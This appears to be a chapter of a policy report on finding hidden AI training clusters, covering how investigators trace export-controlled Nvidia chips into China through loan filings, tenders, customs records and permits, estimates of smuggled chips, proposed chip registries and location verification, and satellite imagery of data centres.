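A principal that pays rent through several fronts leaves bank records for each of them. It also leaves other documents, because someone has to finance the servers, clear them through customs and get permission to build the facilities that house them. Investigators who cannot see bank accounts or enter data centres work from these other documents. They search for filings that mention a particular product, site or person, then connect the company in the filing to others through owners, directors, addresses and phone numbers. A front company can put false information on its own forms, so a lead is worth little until investigators check it against a record that somebody else wrote.

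People take more care over a document when a mistake would cost them money, so it helps to ask why somebody wrote it.

| Record | Why somebody wrote it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan or lease filing | A lender wants a claim on particular machines | Model, value, sometimes address and serial number | Covers only hardware bought on credit |
| Tender or contract award | A public buyer wants bids | Chip model, price, supplier | An award does not prove delivery |
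| Customs declaration | An importer wants the goods released | Sender, receiver, date, value | The declarant chooses the description |
| Building or investment approval | A developer wants permission, often with subsidies | Planned size, power, sometimes the chip | The plan may never happen |
| Equipment order | An operator needs power, cooling or networking | Rough scale | Many other businesses buy transformers and chillers |
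| Job advertisement | An employer needs staff | Hardware and location | Anyone can post one |

### The Shanghai filings

In November 2026 Bloomberg applied this method to the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data-centre site in Shanghai. Business Standard's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026) reprints the report. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, which had shown investors a picture of the site when describing its largest data centre.

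A local company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. As collateral it offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. The filing included the rack's serial number. Reporters entered it in a public warranty database, which returned the manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, and a model name that matched Gigabyte's version of the rack. When another company, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, it had described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, at the same site.

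The serial number let outsiders check the borrower's description. An invented number would probably not have matched the right model. The lender also had a reason to get the details right, since it would have to find and sell the rack if Shuoyao stopped paying. Blackwell chips have always needed an American licence to go to China, so the filing is good evidence that controlled hardware reached Shanghai. It is not conclusive, because somebody could have copied a genuine number from a machine elsewhere. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe a similar trick, alleging that the defendants moved real serial-number stickers onto dummies.

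Gigabyte told Bloomberg that it complies with applicable laws. Citing its policy, it declined to say who first bought the rack or when, so how the rack reached Shanghai is unknown. Shuoyao has not answered Bloomberg's questions, but it said publicly that it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their relationship is "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

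In an earlier report on the same site, Bloomberg matched 22 Dell servers in the filings to a sale by Dell to Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, according to Engadget. Dell ended its business with Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about the deal. The sale identifies a company and a country where investigators can ask questions, but it does not show who sent the servers on to China.

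One GB300 rack is equivalent to about 180 H100e, less than 2% of the 10,000-chip example cluster. *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a wider search by Reuters, which examined dozens of filings in the Chinese central bank's registry of collateral and leased equipment. The filings listed up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment, much of it at the same Shanghai site. The hardware in the example cluster would cost about $350 million.

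Reuters cautions that the records do not establish that the servers held banned chips, or when and how they entered China. One lease allows a rough test. It covered 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989 petaFLOP (989 × 10¹⁵ FLOP) per second:

989 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.97 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip

If the company used the usual 16-bit measure, that is the speed of an H100 and several times that of the H20, the chip Nvidia could lawfully sell in China when the lease began in 2024. But the H800, an earlier chip for the Chinese market, is just as fast on this measure, and Nvidia could sell it there until October 2023. The calculation narrows the list of possible chips but does not show that anybody broke a rule.

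The networking inventory is the most interesting item for finding a training cluster. It included more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards, which link servers at high speed. Nvidia's standard H100 servers have roughly one such card per chip, so this is enough for about 10,000 chips. The 764 servers and modules would hold only about 6,100 chips, assuming eight each. The remaining cards may be spares or belong to machines not pledged as loan collateral. The cards suggest that the site could support a large training run, but a company that openly rents servers to AI developers would buy the same ones.

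Anyone repeating the search needs a guarantor's name. One query returns everything pledged under that name, according to the People's Bank of China's *China to Implement Unified Registration for Pledge of Movable Property and Rights*. China Daily counted 42 million registrations by nearly 18 million guarantors between January 2021 and June 2025. The bank does not review what companies register, so the companies are responsible for its accuracy.

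### Linking one company to another

Bloomberg connected Shuoyao and Kezhan through several small facts. Kezhan's headquarters are half a kilometre from the data centre, in the commercial complex where Shuoyao advertised for engineers to work on H100 and H200 chips. Both companies added "imports and exports" to their registered activities in February 2024. That month, Megaspeed's original parent acquired 16.7% of Kezhan. A Tokyo company ultimately owns the rest, and staff at its registered address would not confirm that it was their office.

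Of these links, shareholdings are stronger evidence than a shared commercial complex, which may house hundreds of unrelated firms. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) gives a better example of clues that support one another. Changkuai, a server company on Nvidia's list of Chinese partners, has a website whose official registration number belongs to Hygon, a chip company on the US Entity List. Changkuai's ten patent applications all name the same three inventors, who also appear on patents from Sugon, Hygon's top shareholder. A match on one common Chinese name would mean little, but a match on all three is unlikely to be a coincidence. None of the companies replied to The Wire China.

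Public announcements can falsely link a company to a site. A 2020 announcement described a partnership between Tencent and a Shanghai district government to develop the Yangtze River Delta site. Tencent told Reuters that it had never owned or operated the project, that others had used its name and trademarks without permission, and that it had no commercial relationship with Megaspeed. An investigator who relied on the announcement could have wrongly named Tencent as the principal.

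### University and military tenders

Public institutions often have to disclose what they want to buy, sometimes including the chip model. C4ADS found the university purchases mentioned earlier by searching Chinese government records for contracts between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. Its report *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* values the 56 restricted chips at $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Small regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales.

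Many of the chips were part of mixed orders. A contract for a medical AI platform at Peking University, for example, covered an Nvidia network switch, a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server in a single lot. A search for contract titles that mention GPUs would miss such a purchase, so analysts have to read the product lists. For an earlier investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents.

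The 56 chips cannot all be counted as smuggled. A state telecoms institute bought four A100s, for example, and Nvidia could lawfully sell that model in China until 2022. Old stock can be resold for years, and contracts seldom include the date a chip entered the country.

Even a notice that names a product can be ambiguous. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which is on the Entity List, published the result of a $22,000 purchase. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that the notice listed "one batch" of RTX 5090 graphics cards and small DGX Spark computers. The notice gave no quantities and did not specify whether the cards were the standard version, which needs a licence for export to China, or the version made for China.

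China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes tenders too. For *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. It found that more than 540 named a specific chip, and 177 named the A100. The 374 suppliers ranged from large listed distributors to one-employee companies that existed only to bid on tenders from a single blacklisted buyer. Some suppliers had switched from trading food to distributing GPUs in a day.

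The largest contract WireScreen found was worth about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 machines at the National University of Defense Technology. The price per machine was $116,000, about a quarter of the highest price per server in the Shanghai leases, so the machines probably held fewer or older chips. Another army body agreed to buy $2.8 million of GPU time from a commercial provider. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, this would pay for 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 6% of the example training run.

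CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 9,000 of the Chinese army's AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). Most had small budgets and deadlines of a few months. A separate article by McFaul and Bresnick, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes a military laboratory that requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 to run Chinese language models, far too few chips for a large training run.

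All these studies find that military buyers kept asking for American chips after the controls began, but they differ over how much this matters. WireScreen sees a supply network that adapted to each round of restrictions. Nvidia's spokesperson called it "silly" to think that China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", according to *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, another Bloomberg investigation, reprinted by The Straits Times. Bloomberg found at least seven military-linked universities seeking H200s but no evidence that they had broken export rules or wanted large numbers. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not let them assess the scale of military use. A few good servers may matter a great deal for weapons research, but Nvidia's point about quantity is hard to dispute for a secret frontier training run.

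### Customs records

Investigators can use customs data to trace hardware across borders, which they cannot do with tenders. In 2025 the open-source investigation group All Eyes on Wagner traced six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. Its report, *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), describes one of the routes. Trade data showed A100s travelling from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam. A Vietnamese electronics company then sent 24 of the chips to a Hong Kong firm in two shipments. An industry association's listing linked the Vietnamese company to the website of a Chinese one.

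C4ADS later found 50 such shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The same Hong Kong firm was one of two that dominated the imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some expensive shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round. But Vietnam also has chip-testing plants, so an honest company has reasons to ship GPUs in and out of the country.

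Descriptions on customs forms are easy to falsify, but other entries on the form may contradict them. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. According to Bloomberg, the customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the housings of storage servers, but the product code, 847150, is for computing servers, and each unit cost $264,108. That price is far too high for a storage chassis but plausible for a server with H100 or H200 chips. The total implies about 42 units, or about 330 chips if each unit held eight.

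Such a contradiction is more useful than a large volume of trade. Trade records show that Aivres, the Chinese-owned Californian supplier, exported billions of dollars of servers to Southeast Asia, but IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* notes that the records do not establish that any restricted chips were illegally sent on to China. Customs records do not track goods past the border, and even a truthful record may name only a freight company as the receiver. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for surges in chip imports that exceed what a region's declared data centres need, though they warn that a state could avoid this check by making its own chips or using older ones.

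### Permits, equipment orders and job advertisements

Developers have to describe a data centre before they build it. In 2025 Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 planned data centres in the western Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. The developers hoped to install about 115,000 H100s and H200s, with around 70% of the computing power in one compound, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). The plans were quite specific. For example, the energy company Nyocor planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

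By June 2025, at least seven of the projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI services. People familiar with the American investigations doubted that any network could smuggle over 100,000 chips, and officials put the number of restricted chips in China at about 25,000. That doubt looks weaker now that Epoch AI has given a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. A better reason to be cautious about the plans is that developers had an incentive to exaggerate, because local officials were offering investors a 20% discount on electricity. Nvidia said that posting requests for restricted GPUs online is not the same as building a working data centre.

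Plans can also reveal the hardware indirectly. Construction documents for the Shanghai site specify how much computing power it should deliver per unit of energy. Bloomberg concluded that this ratio would be extremely difficult to reach with chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies.

Transformers and chillers are weaker clues than network cards, because factories and hospitals buy them too. Orders for both at one site may be a stronger clue. A 10 MW cluster turns almost all its electricity into heat, so it needs cooling to match its power supply, while most factories need much less cooling for the same power. An investigator who found both orders for a supposed warehouse would have reason to ask what was inside. A lawful data centre would place the same orders, but under its own name.

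Job advertisements are the easiest source to search and among the least reliable. Shuoyao's advertisement linked the company to particular chips and an address before the rack's serial number came to light. But a company may be hiring an engineer to look after rented servers in another country, and a start-up may advertise for skills it only hopes to need.

### What document searches miss

Public access to tender records can end at any time. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military, bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $131,000). It also had five contracts to rent computing power from Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Soon afterwards AFP could no longer open that purchase notice or an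 earlier one for two more H200s, according to CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*. The requests CSET studied are also no longer online, and its researchers withheld citations to the originals, so other analysts cannot easily check their reading. Official data sometimes hide the buyer's name, which The Wire China treats as a likely sign of a sensitive state body.

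The amounts are also small. The university contracts and the 50 shipments that C4ADS identified come to about $15 million, roughly 4% of the cost of the example cluster. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips that the documents named. That is a fair inference about smuggling in general, but the uncounted chips could be in one cluster or spread across a thousand laboratories. The loan and lease filings that Reuters found involve much larger sums, up to $270 million, and Reuters could find them because the companies used credit.

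Document searches are biased towards organisations that publish tenders, borrow against their machines or want a subsidy. A government-funded front would not need to do any of these things. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among their 9,000 documents, although the Chinese military buys such systems. Their collection covered only AI-related requests, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that the most sensitive purchases are made through other channels. Finding no tender for a large military training cluster is therefore only weak evidence that no such cluster exists.

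False alarms are just as hard to measure. A university that rents eight H200s may be using them for medical or missile research, and most of the contracts look alike. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers since 2022, but its records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Nobody has published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for any of these searches. Researchers could estimate both by taking a sample of data centres whose hardware they already know and checking how many they could find from documents alone.

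### Borrowing from anti-money-laundering rules

Banks see payments even when there is no loan or published tender. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and to monitor payments to chip makers. Governments would compare the banks' reports with customs data. American banks already file suspicious activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

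A broader system could combine payments with records of company ownership, building permits, power connections and job advertisements. A legitimate new cloud company might also register, order thousands of GPUs, apply for a large power connection and hire engineers within a few months, so these clues together would make investigators more confident that they had found a data centre, but not that anyone was hiding it. Contradictions between records would be better grounds for suspicion, such as a payment for servers when the customs form for the same shipment lists storage chassis, or rent paid by someone other than the tenant.

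A developer hiding a training run could respond by splitting its purchases among front organisations, much as it could split the run among cloud accounts. Banks also usually see the amount and the names of the payer and recipient, but not what was bought, so chip sellers would have to report as well.

The Shanghai loans show a harder limit, which is that lenders who know about restricted chips may not report them. The lenders had descriptions of the hardware, and one was a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. Bloomberg concludes that some Chinese financial institutions knew restricted chips were entering the country and were willing to lend against them. American export rules gave them little reason to tell Washington. If China joined an AI agreement and wanted to enforce it, its central bank could search its registry for every GB300 that a company had pledged, whereas foreign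 reporters can search only one name at a time. If the Chinese government were itself hiding a cluster, it would control both the banks and the registry, so foreign inspectors would have to rely on banks and suppliers outside China.

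## Counting chips: estimates of how many are unaccounted for

Because suppliers outside China make most of the world's AI chips, researchers can estimate how many chips exist, subtract those whose owners they know, and treat the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding. UN inspectors in Iraq could start a similar count from a supplier's files, but chip researchers have to estimate both production and ownership from company accounts and press reports.

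### From factories to a world total

Few companies design advanced AI chips, and most of them depend on the same factories. TSMC makes most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, very fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes monitoring production feasible. Since each chip model uses a fixed number of memory stacks, deliveries from the memory makers could also be used to check the chip makers' figures.

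No inspector has such records today. Epoch AI instead estimates the total from chip sellers' revenue and estimated average prices, arriving at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten, who used the data in July 2026, report 20.2 million chips, but that figure matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents, which differs from the number of physical chips.

Epoch AI then divides the total among owners. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. Some of the results can be checked. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (young cloud companies that specialise in AI), publishes its power capacity, from which Epoch AI infers how many GPUs it runs. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's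 actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that these data trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owner. That sounds like a broad survey, but seven companies seem to account for nearly all of it. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Adding CoreWeave, with about 850,000 H100e, and xAI, with about 550,000, gives:

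0.71 × 20.2 million + 0.85 million + 0.55 million ≈ 15.7 million

The other 4.5 million consists of 1.12 million that Chinese customers bought through official channels and 3.36 million under "Other". Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since a hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for.

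This bound is loose, because a million H100e is 100 times the size of the 10,000-chip example cluster and could finish the example training run in less than a day. It rules out a secret programme on the scale of the largest AI companies, but not one big enough to break every limit proposed so far.

### Why an unknown owner is rarely a hidden one

Most of the owners under "Other" are probably ordinary. Epoch AI lists dozens of smaller neoclouds, companies that buy their own machines, scientific laboratories and "sovereign AI" projects. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" to mean computing that governments outside the United States promote. These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and private companies seem to own most of them. Owners in this category lack their own entries because nobody has compiled a full breakdown. Tesla is included even though it has disclosed a capacity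 of 120,000 H100e.

Errors in the accounts can also be as large as the number of unaccounted-for chips researchers are trying to estimate. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its "Other" category, from which it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips. The mistake had inflated the category by about a million H100e, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten's upper bound.

Delays between sale and operation also make chips appear to be missing. By one Epoch AI estimate, sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. An inspector who compared sales with working machines would have found about 4 million H100e missing, nearly all of them in crates, on ships or in unfinished buildings.

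The ownership figures are also a year old. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Broadcom, which builds Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. The world total has probably more than doubled since the end of 2025, and so has the untraced amount if researchers still trace the same share.

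Some chips in the "Other" category ended up somewhere their sellers had not declared. Epoch AI assumes that smuggled Nvidia chips went mainly through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies, not the large companies it tracks individually. The chips it estimates were smuggled would make up about a fifth of the category.

### Counting the chips that leave

That estimate, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, covers chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A smuggled chip must leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale, and uses each to make a separate estimate of the total.

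It compiled twelve cases of diversion from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations account for about 252,000 H100e, or nine-tenths of the total. The other ten are much smaller, and the smallest involves a college student with six chips.

To estimate a total from known cases, Epoch AI needs a detection rate, the share of diverted chips that has come to light. The second column below shows the 282,000 divided by three possible rates. The third shows the same division after a rough discount for allegations that may be wrong or overstated.

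| Detection rate | No discount (282,000 H100e) | Rough discount (153,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The discount matters because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI's model therefore lets the share of the Supermicro servers that reached China lie anywhere between half and all, and the share of Megaspeed's missing GPUs anywhere between none and all. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall. Taking the middle of the first two ranges, and about 30,000 H100e for the smaller cases, gives the figure in the table:

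(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

This shortcut gives a result close to that of the full model, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn values. The model's median estimate for diversion is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate is the weakest input, and nobody has measured it for AI chips. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the range as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The choice hardly affects the median, but using 60% instead of 80% would raise the low-end discounted total in the table from about 190,000 to 255,000.

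### Counting the chips that arrive

The resale estimate uses a method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are under American export controls, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips.

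Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, while buyers arrange the rest themselves. Taking the middle of each range on a multiplicative scale gives:

75 dealers × 1,560 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

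Epoch AI's final figure for 2024, which combines both routes, is somewhat higher at 169,000 chips. For 2025 it had fewer press counts, so it widened its estimate of the number of dealers to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US had banned sales of the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, one company moved almost $400 million of chips.

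The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e over the two years, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI takes a weighted average of the simulated results of the two routes, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of about 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though resale has less weight, because both methods occasionally produce very high totals and averaging lets those totals raise the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But the two methods share five cases, and both depend heavily on what journalists found. Both would miss a smuggler who avoids brokers, advertisements and reporters, so the interval is probably too narrow.

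At the median estimate, smuggled chips would have made up roughly a third of China's computing power and about 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, they would have made up more than half of China's.

### How far other estimates agree

CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended this estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares these results with its own, with small differences in rounding.

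| Median estimate | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the CNAS estimate in chips and 47% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e). The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer models. For 2024, it estimates that 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or the closely related H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate. For 2025, it assumes that about half were from the newer Blackwell generation.

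The three estimates of chip numbers support each other less than their agreement suggests. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model closely follows CNAS's, so an error in the original dealer counts would affect all three.

CNAS also checked more directly by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. Together, the listings implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable", and dealers can easily advertise chips they do not have. The search does at least support the idea that the trade involves tens of thousands of chips or more.

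None of the estimates shows how many smuggled chips ended up in the same place, and that number matters most for a secret training run. The orders reporters describe are modest. One dealer told the New York Times that companies typically bought 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI's cases include a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. A cluster of that size would need about a year to match the example run, so a hidden developer would have to combine several such orders. The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

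### A registry that starts at the factory

These estimates all start from sales figures and press reports, so improving them will not close the gaps. A registry would instead record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and its operators would update the entry whenever the chip changed hands. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry, and six would also track production.

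Factory tracking gives the registry a reliable starting total. Inspectors would follow every new chip from manufacture through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. The rules would prohibit transfers outside the system by default, and production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for new chips. It would also simplify the search for hidden clusters, since inspectors would only have to find chips that existed when the agreement began. Their analysis leaves out the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be severe. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would all have to let inspectors into their most valuable companies.

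American officials could start with a smaller step. CNAS suggests that BIS, the export-control agency, use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owner. This would create a record at the point where most diversions happen. A front company could lie, but even a false notice would give investigators an address to visit.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Bloomberg's figures left about 50,000 of them unexplained. Without an independent registry, outsiders cannot tell whose count is right.

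### Chips that report where they are

A registry entry is only as reliable as the last inspection, so CNAS also recommends using the chips themselves to help verify their location. Software can estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 km away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer if the reply really comes from that chip.

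Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from the Georgetown centre CSET that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough for export controls, which need to tell Malaysia from mainland China. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement might need to know which building a chip is in, and they would still have to visit to find out.

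Nvidia already offers software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which customers install themselves. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company will inspect some sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. The software covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, while CoreWeave alone owned about 520,000 at the end of 2025.

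A customer with something to hide can also leave the software off. The most useful signal may therefore be a sold chip that never reports. Some of these chips will be broken or in storage, so the seller would need to visit to check, and a front company would need working chips to show the visitor.

Physical trackers can follow a shipment before anyone switches the chips on. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed them in some shipments they thought likely to go to China. Placement matters, because the repacking in the alleged Supermicro scheme would have separated the servers from any tracker in the original boxes. Trackers work best when officials already suspect a buyer, and they don't help count chips sold to buyers nobody suspects.

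### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, the original bill gave companies six months to add a "location verification mechanism" to export-controlled chips. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if someone diverted or tampered with their products.

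The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In November lawmakers circulated revised wording to attach to the annual defence bill, a move that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links to the controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December. The defence bill could appear within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of passing, but it is not yet law.

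Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If the final wording lets companies choose between the two, some may opt for a list of machines that the customer maintains, which a dishonest customer could falsify. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. That objection is harder to sustain now that Nvidia is requiring customers to use its own tracking software.

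### Chips that tracking would miss

A registry that began today would start with tens of millions of H100e already in use. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, these older chips would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. But their number would fall only as they wore out, and 10,000 old H100s would still be enough for the example run. Governments would have to declare existing chips when they joined, and each side would have to check the other's declaration against sales records. Owners could also falsely claim to have scrapped chips they had moved, so the registry would need proof of destruction.

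Chinese production is harder to count from outside. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group, because it has not yet estimated who bought them, and it assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia runs on Ascend chips and has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. The Horinger site is probably several times the size of the example cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, but China would not need one, because it could keep inspectors out of a known factory.

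The largest gap is among chips that researchers have traced to an owner but not to a user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates use by five leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its median estimates total about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, well under half of the 16 million then running. Cloud customers, advertising systems and other businesses presumably used most of the rest.

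The ranges are wide even for these five developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind uses between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100e. The estimate is uncertain because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between its laboratory, its products and its cloud customers. The difference between the two figures equals about 150 example clusters. Nothing suggests that Google is hiding a training run, but a registry of chip owners would not reveal one.

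## Satellite and aerial images of data centres

Sales records can show who bought chips, but not always which building the chips went into. Satellites can photograph a building without its owner's permission, and a large data centre has equipment that few other buildings need. Analysts still have to know roughly where to look, and even then small sites may not stand out.

### What a data centre looks like from above

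A data hall looks like a warehouse, with a large, flat and often white roof, so its surroundings are more revealing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of that size with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on three features that together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories.

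The most useful feature for identifying a data centre in these images is its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Air-cooled chillers look like long boxes with grids of small fans on top, while cooling towers have fewer but much larger fans. The second feature is a row of backup generators, usually diesel, beside the building. The third is a substation, where power arrives from the grid. American substations are usually open lots full of metal frames and transformers, but Chinese ones are often inside a building.

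Some data centres have no obvious fans outside, the most useful feature to look for in images. Amazon's standard data halls lack them, yet a single hall can house tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Construction is easier to see than operation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are enough to show land clearing and new buildings. The Federation of American Scientists used these and sharper images to check a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

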